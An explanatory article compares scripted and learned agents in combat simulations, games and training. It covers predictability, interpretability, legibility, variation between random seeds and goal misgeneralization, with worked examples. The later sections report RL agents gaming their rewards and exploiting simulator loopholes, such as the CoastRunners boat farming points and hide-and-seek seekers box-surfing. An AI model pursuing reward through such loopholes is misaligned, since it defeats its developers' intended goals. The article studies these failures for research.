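# Scripted and Learned Agents in Simulations: Predictability, Interpretability, Validation and Trust

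## What are scripted and learned agents, and what does it mean to predict or inspect one?

A computer simulation runs a model of some part of the world forward in time. Armed forces use simulations to train staff and compare plans, traffic researchers use them to study road changes before construction, and many video games are simulations in which a player takes part. Most of these simulations need other participants, such as enemy units, drivers or opposing players. An agent is the software that decides what one of them does next. In military work, a simulated unit controlled by software is called a computer-generated force.

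The two main kinds of agent are scripted agents, whose behaviour developers write as rules, and learned policies, whose behaviour is fitted by a training procedure. A third, more recent kind uses a large language model to turn a text description of the situation into an action. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, report that most strategy games and combat simulations with intelligent agents rely on hard-coded methods. They also make the usual comparison, that scripts are predictable and consistent but cope badly with situations their writers did not foresee, while learned policies adapt but make decisions in a black box. Whether that comparison is right depends a good deal on what "predictable" and "black box" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

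### How a script chooses

The simplest script is a list of if-then rules. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a doctoral dissertation on combat agents, describes how such systems work. An inference engine compares the "if" side of every rule with the current facts. Several rules often match at once, so the program needs a way to pick one, such as taking the most specific rule or the one with the highest priority. Someone who has read all the rules but does not know how the program chooses among matching rules cannot always predict what the agent will do.

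A finite-state machine divides an agent's behaviour into a fixed set of states, with one active at a time. Each state has its own actions, and explicit conditions determine when the agent switches states. A simulated guard might stand watch, start fighting when an enemy comes close, and run away when its health drops. To predict what the guard will do, an observer needs to know its active state as well as its surroundings, since a guard already running away may act differently from one still on watch in the same surroundings.

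A behaviour tree is a hierarchy whose leaves each test a condition or carry out an action. The nodes above the leaves control the order in which they run. A sequence node runs its children one after another, a selector node tries each child until one succeeds, and a parallel node runs several together. The program normally works through the tree from top to bottom and left to right.

The scripted agent in Atlatl is a behaviour tree small enough to describe in full. Atlatl is a deliberately simple combat simulation from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, in which a blue and a red side fight over a board of hexagons and score points for damaging each other and for holding urban hexagons. Black gives the script's rules for infantry, which can attack or move one hexagon at a time:

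1. Add up the remaining health of each side's units. If the agent's own side has at least as much as the enemy, its posture is offensive; otherwise it is defensive.
2. If any enemy stands on an adjacent hexagon, attack. If there are several, pick one at random, each with the same probability.
3. If there is no enemy in range, list the hexagons the unit could legally occupy next, including its present one, and give each a score. In the offensive posture the score is the distance to the nearest enemy plus the distance to the nearest urban hexagon. In the defensive posture it is the distance to the nearest urban hexagon alone.
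4. Move to the hexagon with the lowest score.

Suppose a unit has one enemy three hexagons to the east and one city three hexagons to the north-west, with nothing else on the board. In the offensive posture, stepping north-east scores 2.65 + 2.65, which is about 5.29. Stepping straight towards the enemy or the city scores 5.61, and staying put scores 6. The unit goes north-east, between its two objectives, because that step has the lowest score. In the defensive posture only the city counts, so the unit goes north-west.

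If the city is instead three hexagons to the west, directly opposite the enemy, then in the offensive posture a step east scores 2 + 4, a step west scores 4 + 2, and staying put scores 3 + 3. All three tie at 6, the lowest score available. Black gives no rule for breaking such a tie, so the move depends on some detail of the code, such as the order in which it lists the hexagons, and a reader can't predict it from the script's four steps.

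### How a trained network chooses

In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent receives the state of the environment, $s$, at each step and takes an action, $a$. The environment returns a numerical reward, $r$, and a new state, $s'$. The policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time. The developers write the reward and the training procedure, but they do not write the behaviour directly.

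Since an action can pay off much later, many RL methods estimate an action value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the best possible policy these values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards, averaged over the possible outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Black and Darken set it to 0.93, so a reward ten decisions away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

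Their algorithm, the Deep Q-Network, uses a neural network to estimate these values and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to bring the two sides of the equation closer together. The agent acts entirely at random at the start of training, and the share of random actions then falls steadily to 1%. After training, the developers can freeze the weights and have the agent always take the action with the highest estimated value.

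Such a network could control the offensive unit from the example. Its input is a stack of 18 grids covering the board, which record information such as whose turn it is among the units, the health of every unit, the terrain and the owner of each city. Its output is a number for each possible action. If the numbers were 31 for north-east, 28 for north-west and 12 for staying put (invented values), the unit would go north-east, the same move the script would produce.

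Both procedures score the options and choose the best one, which is the lowest score for the script and the highest for the network. The script's 5.29 is the sum of two distances measurable on the map. The network's 31 is an estimate of future reward, learned over millions of steps of play (ten million in Black and Darken's experiment). A developer can make cities matter less in the script's choices by reducing the weight on one term, but the network has no such term to adjust.

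### Four properties that people run together

An agent is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same situation. Black and Darken describe their script's responses as deterministic. That is true of the movement rule, except when there are ties, but not of the attack rule, which picks a target at random whenever more than one enemy is in range. The frozen network that always takes its top-valued action is deterministic, though it may still surprise everyone who watches it. The whole simulation is also deterministic in the sense that a developer who fixes the seed of the random number generator can replay a game move for move. That is useful for debugging, but a player facing the agent doesn't know the seed.

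*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) defines objective predictability as a user's demonstrated ability to say how a system will behave in a situation the user has not seen before. It separates two reasons for failing at this. The reason is epistemic if the user has not seen enough of the system, and aleatory if the system itself behaves randomly, in which case more observation does not help. The Atlatl script poses a small aleatory problem because it chooses its target at random. The frozen network poses only the epistemic problem, which more observation could in principle remove. In practice, six units a side can stand on a ten-by-ten board in roughly $10^{18}$ different ways, before counting damage or terrain, so an observer has to generalise from a tiny sample.

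People are also poor judges of how well they can predict. In one experiment, Schuff and colleagues showed 200 participants 20 decisions by a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to guess its decisions on new sentences. Explanations of the program's decisions changed how predictable participants felt it was, but not how often they guessed right. Random noise in the program made their guesses less accurate but did not make the program feel less predictable. A review classifier is very different from an opponent in a wargame, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat instructors' impression that a script is predictable as a measurement of its predictability.

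Predictability also depends on what the observer is trying to foresee. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for forecasting outcomes such as success or safety, because forecasting every step is often impractical and sometimes pointless. Its main example compares six self-driving systems with the same average performance. For some, failures can be predicted just from how winding the road is or how dense the fog is, while for others no simple pattern predicts them. An agent in a simulation can likewise be predictable in one respect and not in another. An analyst comparing plans may only need to know whether the agent will take a city, while a trainer may need to know which way it will turn next.

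Interpretability concerns what a person can learn by inspecting an agent's internal workings. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is about models that make predictions from data, but its distinctions are also useful for agents. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from inputs to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it can be proved to settle on a single solution. Lipton separates all three from explanations produced after the fact, which can sound convincing without describing how the model works.

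On this analysis, the Atlatl script is decomposable because every part of it has a plain meaning. A single decision is also simulatable, though tedious to work through. With seven candidate hexagons, six enemies and two cities, a person who follows the rules literally has to work out 56 distances. Simulating a whole game by hand is not feasible. The network's inputs are decomposable, because each grid records something a soldier would recognise, but its weights are not. On a ten-by-ten board, one layer of Black and Darken's network alone has about 3.3 million weights.

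Even so, not all scripts are interpretable. Lipton points out that an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that a large model can take little effort to follow for a single decision. A tree may have thousands of nodes while each decision passes through only a dozen, so a person can easily trace any decision without ever grasping the whole tree. Researchers who want to keep their trees simulatable therefore limit the depth, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

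The well-known survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the levels as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too strong if simulating a model only means getting the right output. Someone with a pencil could compute the output of a network with a dozen weights without knowing what any of the weights stood for. It is safer to test the abilities separately. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this with multiple-choice questions, measuring simulatability by asking people for a formula's output and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves as one variable changes.

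The concept of legibility comes from robotics. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call motion legible if an observer can infer the goal from it quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two inferences run in opposite directions, from action to goal and from goal to action. This sense of "predictable" is narrower than the one above because it takes the goal as known. Their example is a robot hand reaching for one of two objects close together. People expect the direct path, but for much of the way it leaves them unsure which object the robot is reaching for. A path that bends away from the wrong object makes the goal clear earlier but looks odd. In their user studies, some oddness helped convey intent, but too much confused people and lowered their confidence.

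*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual formula for the legibility of a path $\xi$ that lasts until time $T$:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^*\mid \xi_{[0\to t]})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

Here $P(g^*\mid \xi_{[0\to t]})$ is the probability an observer gives to the true goal $g^*$ after watching the path up to time $t$, and $f(t)$ gives more weight to early moments. The score is the weighted average of this probability, so a path scores higher if the observer becomes confident of the true goal sooner.

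The Atlatl unit from the first example shows how much legibility can differ from the other properties. Its offensive step to the north-east brings it closer to the enemy and to the city by exactly the same amount. An observer who has read the script can predict that step perfectly, but one who hasn't can't tell from it whether the unit is making for the enemy or the city, and stays at 50–50. The defensive step towards the city raises that observer's probability for the city from 50% to about 83%, under a simplified version of Dragan and Srinivasa's model in which a detour makes a goal exponentially less likely. The code is equally readable in both cases. Which property should take priority can also depend on the circumstances, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that robots move more predictably as uncertainty grows.

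### Putting numbers on predictability

The entropy of an agent's action distribution measures how random it is in a given state:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a\mid s)$$

For the Atlatl script, the entropy is 0 bits with one enemy in range, 1 bit with two, and about 1.58 bits with three. This limits how well any observer can predict the target, however well informed they are. With three enemies in range, nobody can name the target more than a third of the time on average. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that an observer will predict well, though. The frozen network has zero entropy everywhere, so any difficulty in predicting it comes from the observer's limits.

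Training a learned policy involves random choices, so repeating it with a different seed can produce a different policy, a problem with no real counterpart in scripts. A simple measure of this is disagreement, the share of a fixed set of test situations in which two such policies choose different actions. If disagreement is high, what an observer learned about the old agent may be of little use after retraining. Comparing scores is not a good substitute, since two policies can play quite differently and still earn similar scores. Black and Darken trained their agents from five seeds, but each seed also produced a different set of scenarios, so the spread in their results mixes the effect of training with the effect of the scenarios.

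The most direct way to measure an agent's predictability is to show people (or a program) some of its behaviour, present new situations, and calculate the share they predict correctly. This figure means little without a baseline. With seven possible moves, random guessing is right about 14% of the time, and always guessing "towards the city" might do much better.

Accuracy per decision can also make an agent seem more predictable than it is. If an observer predicts 90% of single decisions correctly and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting ten in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. To reach 90% over those ten decisions, the observer would need almost 99% accuracy on each. An Atlatl game of 40 phases gives each side 20 turns, so a side with six surviving units makes 120 decisions, and the chance of predicting all of them at 90% accuracy each is about three in a million.

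Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail in either direction. If the observer's errors all come from one kind of situation, such as fights near water, they will cluster, and long runs without a mistake will be more common than the formula suggests. Someone who has to forecast the whole game in advance has the opposite problem, because after one wrong guess, later guesses start from the wrong unit positions. An observer who sees the real board before each guess avoids this and will record a higher accuracy for the same agent.

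## How predictable and readable are scripted agents in practice?

The best argument for scripts is that when an agent surprises someone, a developer can trace the action to a rule, edit the rule and test the effect. The Atlatl infantry unit, for example, switches to its defensive posture once its side falls behind on total health. A single hit at the far end of the board can put its side behind, so a player may see the unit turn away from the enemy and head for a city when nothing near it has changed. A developer will find the cause in the script's first step, the health comparison. The developer could make the unit defensive only when its side is more than 10% behind, then play the old and new versions from the same starting positions and compare the results.

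In COYOTE 98, a US Air Force demonstration of training technology, a human pilot in an F-16 simulator gave spoken orders to a wingman controlled by TacAir-Soar, a rule-based system that flies simulated military aircraft. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, describe how the pilot's imprecise wording let the wingman drift out of sight. When the pilot then told it to turn to heading 270, the wingman asked for an authentication code and flew straight on. It was following a theatre procedure for verifying unknown directives, so anyone who knew the rule could explain the reply, even though it looked like disobedience.

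Neither example shows that anyone would have predicted the action. Explaining a surprising action is easier than predicting it, because the developer already knows which situation to examine and doesn't have to think of it first.

### Rules that interrupt each other

In the doctoral dissertation *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) describes preparing simulated fighter aircraft as opponents for F-16 pilots. Those that ran on lists of if-then rules looked erratic and indecisive at certain moments. If a fighter was attacking one aircraft while a second attacked it, it would switch back and forth between attacking and defending, because small movements by the other two aircraft kept changing which rules applied. An algorithm had assembled these lists from hand-written rules, using a method called dynamic scripting, so no person had designed each list as a whole.

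LWACS, a lightweight simulator that Toubman used for earlier experiments, provides a simple example of how such switching can arise. According to Toubman, it checks an aircraft's rules 50 times a second and, if several match, applies only the one with the highest priority, using list order to break ties. Suppose a red fighter has two rules (invented for this example). The attack rule, with priority 5, applies when red's radar is tracking an enemy. The defence rule, with priority 8, makes red turn away when its warning receiver detects an enemy radar.

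1. Red is tracking an aircraft called Blue 1. Only the attack rule matches, so red closes in.
2. A second aircraft, Blue 2, turns slightly, and its radar cone, 30 degrees wide in tracking mode, now covers red. Both rules match. The defence rule has the higher priority, so red starts to turn away.
3. Blue 2's nose moves by a degree or two, which leaves red just outside the cone. The defence rule no longer matches. Red still has Blue 1 on its radar, so it turns back to attack.
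4. Blue 2's nose moves back, and the sequence repeats from step 2.

Every switch has a simple explanation that can be found in a log of the rules that fired, and the priorities work exactly as their author intended. But these two rules keep no record of what red was doing a fiftieth of a second earlier, so a defensive turn can end as soon as its trigger does. Toubman remarks that the switching may be quite effective in automated fights, so a developer who looked only at the scores could miss the problem. He judged the switching unacceptable in a simulation with human pilots because it was so unlike human behaviour.

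This kind of trouble becomes more likely as a list grows. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might match at the same moment, and a hundred rules form 4,950, not counting larger combinations. Many of these pairs can never match together, but someone has to work out which. Toubman notes more generally that modellers find it hard to keep track of possible interactions as a script gets longer. This also applies to lists written entirely by hand, although a bad combination is more likely to be noticed when a person writes the whole list than when an algorithm selects rules by their results.

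Toubman changed the algorithm so that it built finite-state machines. If a fighter in a defensive state detects a new opponent mid-turn, it keeps turning unless the machine contains a transition for that event. Designers can draw the machine as a diagram and see every possible change of state.

A state machine can still oscillate. If red leaves its defensive state as soon as the radar warning stops, and returns as soon as the warning resumes, it will behave exactly as before. To prevent this, the designer has to choose a better exit condition, such as ten seconds without a warning. An LWACS rule list can hold the same memory, because its rules can read and change a state variable. The advantage of the state machine is that its designer has to decide what ends each state.

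The number of states in a state machine can double with each independent yes-or-no fact the agent has to remember, so an agent that remembers ten such facts may need 1,024 states. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, recommend hierarchical models to avoid this "state explosion". They also consider behaviour trees easier to modify than state machines as models become complex, because every node returns success, failure or "still running" in the same way, so a developer can insert a new branch anywhere.

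### Large rule bases and many agents

Hand-written rules can cover a wide range of missions. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar, which uses such rules, could carry out most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. In a 1997 exercise, it flew all the simulated US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. Its aircraft are scripted agents, since people wrote the rules that determine their actions, but Nielsen and colleagues call them "unscripted" because they choose their own actions once they have a mission.

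Its developers worked hard to keep the rules readable. They hyperlinked the rules to the military doctrine, documents and expert interviews that supported them, and let users inspect an aircraft's decision-making as it flew. But Nielsen and colleagues report that the experts who evaluated the system wanted to understand what went into its decisions better than they could by looking at its inputs. In response, the developers added a graphic display showing each aircraft's awareness of the situation and the resulting decision. Access to the rules had not been enough, because the experts also needed to know which facts an aircraft was acting on.

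The same system took part in RoadRunner 98, a five-day training exercise in July 1998, and flew more than 200 sorties. Many of its aircraft had orders to attack air defences or enemy airfields, and they relied on escorts to keep enemy fighters away. On the first two days they shot down more aircraft than the human trainees did, but they were so busy chasing enemy fighters that they neglected their own missions. If the air defences survived, they were likely to destroy the aircraft sent to bomb the airfield, and more enemy fighters could then take off from it. By the end of the week the TacAir-Soar aircraft almost always reached their targets.

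Nielsen and colleagues attribute this change to the trainees, who had become better at their part of the mission. Even someone who knew every TacAir-Soar rule would have had to forecast how well the human pilots would fly to predict whether an airfield would be bombed.

Even when every agent follows the same simple rule and no humans take part, the group's behaviour may not be apparent from the rule. One example is a one-lane road divided into numbered cells, with traffic moving towards the higher numbers. At each step, a car moves forward one cell if the cell ahead was empty when the step began, and otherwise it waits. Four cars are queuing in cells 5 to 8 with a clear road ahead, and more cars are approaching in cells 3, 1 and so on. In one step, the front car leaves cell 8 for cell 9, the three behind it wait, and the car in cell 3 joins the queue at cell 4. The queue has moved back one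 cell, to cells 4 to 7, and after another step it occupies cells 3 to 6.

The queue moves backwards even though no car does, and nothing in the rule describes queues. A developer who tested one car at a time would see no errors but would learn nothing about the queue. A reader can work out the effect by hand for this road, but with several lanes, different speeds and drivers who sometimes brake at random, the practical way to find out where queues form is to run the simulation.

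### What game developers report

Commercial game development provides evidence about everyday work with scripts. For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who create game agents. Seven worked at large studios, four at small independent ones and six in industrial research labs. The studio staff mostly used hand-written methods, such as state machines and behaviour trees, while the lab staff used machine learning.

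Seven of the 17 stressed the importance of designers' control over agents, but a script did not always provide it. One designer at a large studio worked with behaviour trees whose important logic was, by policy, kept inside blocks of code that the designer could not read. Designers could read the tree as a diagram and reorder its blocks, but for most other changes they had to ask an engineer to write a new block or expose a setting.

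Several other developers had trouble with utility systems, which score the available actions with numerical formulas, much as the Atlatl script scores hexagons, and use the scores to choose between them. A developer can read each formula, but participants described tuning many of them together as tedious and opaque. One engineer warned that changing the response to one set of inputs without a matching change elsewhere soon caused unintended dangerous behaviour. Another found that adjusting the curves often made no immediately visible difference. This weakens the third step in the case for scripts, because a developer who can't see what an edit did hasn't really tested it.

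Reusing an agent in a new setting caused further surprises. At one studio, developers put a large boss monster on a map made for small creatures. Players could hide where the monster could not reach them, and it stood still. The developers added a script on top of its behaviour tree that made it back away from the hiding place to lure the player out, then resume its normal behaviour. Each such exception fixes a visible problem but adds another rule that may interact with the rest.

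Testing also took a lot of effort. Developers at small studios had to do all of it themselves. At one large studio, a designer still had to play the game personally, because professional testers might report unusual but intended behaviour as a bug. One engineer's team once used automatic checks, such as whether an agent had jumped since the game began, but these were no use in a more open-ended game.

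A script that its developer can read easily may still need extra work before players can understand the agent's behaviour, because players never see the rules. Designers told Jacob and colleagues that players need to anticipate an enemy's moves, or notice that it has spotted them, in time to react. To make this possible, studios often gave agents spoken lines, known as barks, that announced what they were doing. Barks also made simple decision-making sound more sophisticated than it was.

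The people using reinforcement learning also had complaints. One designer said each experiment took days rather than hours, which limited how many ideas they could try. The interviews cannot be used to estimate how often any of these problems occurs, because the sample was small, participants helped recruit one another, and the interviewers asked about difficulties. They do show that experienced developers found some hand-written agents hard to control and tune.

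Gotojuch's doctoral thesis, *Controlled Design of Human-Like Agents with Context-Guided Learning* (2025), written in collaboration with the game studio Robot Gentleman, describes the industry's hand-written agents as transparent and highly controllable but limited in adaptive and human-like behaviour. This is one researcher's summary of current practice, not a new survey. It fits the 2020 interviews if "transparent" means transparent to an engineer with access to all the code.

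### Predictable opponents in training

In training, an opponent can be too predictable. Toubman warns, based on earlier literature and not his own measurements, that trainees may become bored or learn to exploit an opponent's habits instead of practising the skills the exercise is meant to teach. Aptima's *the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training*, a contractor's page in favour of learned opponents, makes a similar claim about proficient trainees. It adds that novices can make mistakes so unusual that a scripted opponent has no response. Both effects are plausible, but neither source establishes how much training value is lost.

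Gorton and colleagues report that computer-generated forces in today's pilot training behave predictably and often unrealistically, so instructors have to control many aspects of them by hand. In the Netherlands Aerospace Centre's research simulator for four F-16 pilots, for example, the instructor station has five monitors. One displays the software that runs the opponents' behaviour models and lets the instructor inspect and change their behaviour during a flight. Intervening this way can rescue an exercise, but it takes up the instructor's attention. It also makes the script a less reliable guide to what the opponent will do, and two groups of trainees may no longer face the same opponent.

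Much of the problem comes from having too few scripts. An instructor with four scripts could choose one at random before each fight. The opponent would still be predictable to the instructor, but a trainee who knew all four scripts would have only a one-in-four chance of guessing the right one before the opening moves revealed it.

Producing those scripts takes a lot of work, however. In the process Toubman describes, a training specialist writes a specification, a subject-matter expert refines it and a programmer turns it into a model. All three then test the model together, and they often discover only at this stage that the specification left out some necessary behaviour. Roos (2021), introducing an interview with Toubman, likewise describes the work as largely manual, slow and dependent on specialised knowledge. Reuse saves little of this work, since developers reuse only 10 to 15% of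 behaviour models, according to one estimate that Toubman cites.

Gorton and colleagues describe a study in which Källström and colleagues asked 25 pilots what they wanted from simulated agents. The pilots considered deterministic behaviour essential for basic training, and wanted challenging opponents only for practising procedures and flying full missions.

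## Where does the unpredictability of learned policies come from?

A frozen network that always takes its top-valued action can meet the pilots' demand for deterministic opponents as well as a script can. Its behaviour can still be surprising, because the developers' choice of reward, training scenarios and algorithm leaves much of it undetermined. Some of it depends on chance and on accidental regularities in those scenarios. Mistakes in the reward or the simulator can also produce behaviour that nobody intended, and an opponent can steer the finished policy into situations that training barely covered.

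### Same training, different behaviour

The training seed determines the network's initial weights, the agent's early random actions and, in many set-ups, the scenarios it meets. In reinforcement learning, small differences between runs can grow because the agent produces its own training data by acting. If an agent happens to win an early fight on the left flank, it will go left more often, gain more experience there and improve at it. An agent trained with a different seed may do the same on the right, and both may score well.

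*“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two players trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. If each pair settles on its lever by chance, players from different pairs will match only one time in nine and average about 0.11. More training wouldn't help, because the reward is the same for all nine levers.

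Early research on random seeds mainly studied their effect on scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), so seeds alone could make one algorithm appear better than another. We can learn little from this result about whether the runners moved differently.

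Some variation that appears to come from the training seed is variation between games played by the same agent. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents from ten seeds with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, then had each trained agent play its game 100 times. On Q\*bert, individual agents trained with one of the algorithms had two separate clusters of scores. The average, about 2,425, fell between the clusters, where there were few final scores. On Space Invaders, the two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled scores from different seeds. Watching one game from each agent isn't enough to tell whether scores vary within each agent or between agents.

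More recently, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) compared the behaviour of trained policies directly, using 18 simulated movement tasks and ten seeds for each method. It measured how far the policies' action probabilities diverged in the same states. Standard training produced high scores but very large divergences. On one running task, one filmed policy began with a small hop, another began by walking, and a third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump.

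Even if all three gaits are acceptable, a developer who changes the reward and retrains may credit a new gait to the new reward when a new seed alone would have produced it.

Hussing and colleagues also propose a remedy. It applies to policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the policy favours the action with the highest estimated value. In an invented example with only two available moves, suppose the estimated values of north-east and north-west are 31 and 28 in one run, and 29 and 30 in another. At a temperature of 1, the first policy goes north-east 95% of the time and the second only 27%. At a temperature of 10, the two policies are much more alike, going north-east 57% and 48% of the time.

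Hussing and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the temperature in both runs is at least the largest gap between their value estimates for a state, divided by a constant $\kappa$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their policies in that state is at most $2\kappa$. One run's estimates aren't available to the other during training, so the practical method trains two value networks within each run and uses their disagreement in place of the gap between runs. The temperature starts high and falls as the two networks converge. The method cut the divergence between runs by about a factor of 100, with little or no loss of score at well-chosen settings. At the strictest setting, scores fell by roughly 5% with one base algorithm and by more than 10% with the other.

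As in the invented example, policies can become more alike partly because each becomes more random, which makes its next move harder to predict even for an observer who knows the policy perfectly. This can't fully explain the experimental result, because the distance between the actions the policies actually took over 100 steps also fell. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) suggests a possible way around the problem. In cooperative games, training with more randomness made separately trained policies far more compatible. Always taking the most probable action after training often recovered the score lost by training this way, and it also removes most of the randomness.

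Incompatibility is clearest when agents have to cooperate. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give hints to help the team score up to 25 points. In the Other-Play experiments, 12 agents trained with one method averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another. The agents had developed private codes for their hints. For example, one agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

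That gap overstates the effect of the seed, because the 12 agents also had different network architectures. *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* also reports results for another agent, whose unfamiliar partners differed from it only in their seed. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with them. The researchers had selected this agent for playing well with others, so a typical one may do worse. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) provides a cleaner comparison, with three players and ten seeds. Agents trained with Other-Play, a method meant to prevent such private codes, scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 with agents from other runs. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) still found that two established methods, one of them Other-Play, scored high with familiar partners and poorly with unfamiliar ones.

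In one test, differences in the code added no measurable incompatibility between agents beyond what different seeds had already caused. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained eight seeds of each of 22 versions of Other-Play in a different cooperative game, Yokai. They discarded the 11 versions that played badly even with familiar partners. Agents from the remaining versions scored 4.89 on average with agents from other seeds of the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. The result covers one game and one method, and it applies only to versions that learned to play well.

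### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Agents trained from different seeds can also agree with each other and all be wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that kept their skills in a new environment but used them to pursue a goal their developers had not intended. Its best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only way to score.

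In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so a policy of going right earned exactly as much reward as a policy of going to the coin. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence.

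The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. A developer who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall and predicted its next move wrongly.

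Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. This fix is easy when developers know which cue to vary, but a wargame may have many candidates. For example, if the enemy headquarters is in a city in every training scenario, a policy that attacks cities may score as well as one that attacks headquarters, but it would do worse if the headquarters were in a forest.

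A cue can also mislead an agent when it matches the goal only imperfectly. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

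The random seed used in training can affect which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on small mazes and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. In one experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their seed learned to reach a yellow line. Each agent then faced a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour in 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many went for the line while others still went for the gem.

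An important part of the explanation is that computers store yellow as a high red value and a high green value with no blue, so in training an agent can find a yellow line equally well by looking for red or green. An agent that relies on green will treat a green line as the goal, while one that relies on red will prefer the yellow gem. In a version with black backgrounds, each agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

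Some behaviours appeared in very few seeds. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If about one run in 500 produces such an agent, a study with ten seeds has only a 2% chance of including one.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to address the problem through the choice of training levels. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so a cue that fails in one level in 1,000 loses the agent at most about 0.1% of its possible reward, if all levels are worth the same. Minimax regret training instead minimises the agent's largest regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. A level in which "go right" fails completely therefore counts heavily, however rare it is.

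The paper proves that approximately maximising the average can leave an agent with the wrong goal, and that approximately minimising the worst expected regret prevents this. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires. The approach also depends on the level generator, because the search for the worst level is limited to levels the generator can produce.

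### Loopholes in the reward and the simulator

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the agent scored badly on the test levels. An agent can also score well by doing something its developers did not want. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), a post for OpenAI, describes an early example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent's reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course, not by finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets every time they reappeared. Although it crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

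*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that exploited a loophole in their simulator. The researchers trained hiders and seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents move by applying force to their own bodies, even while holding the box they were standing on.

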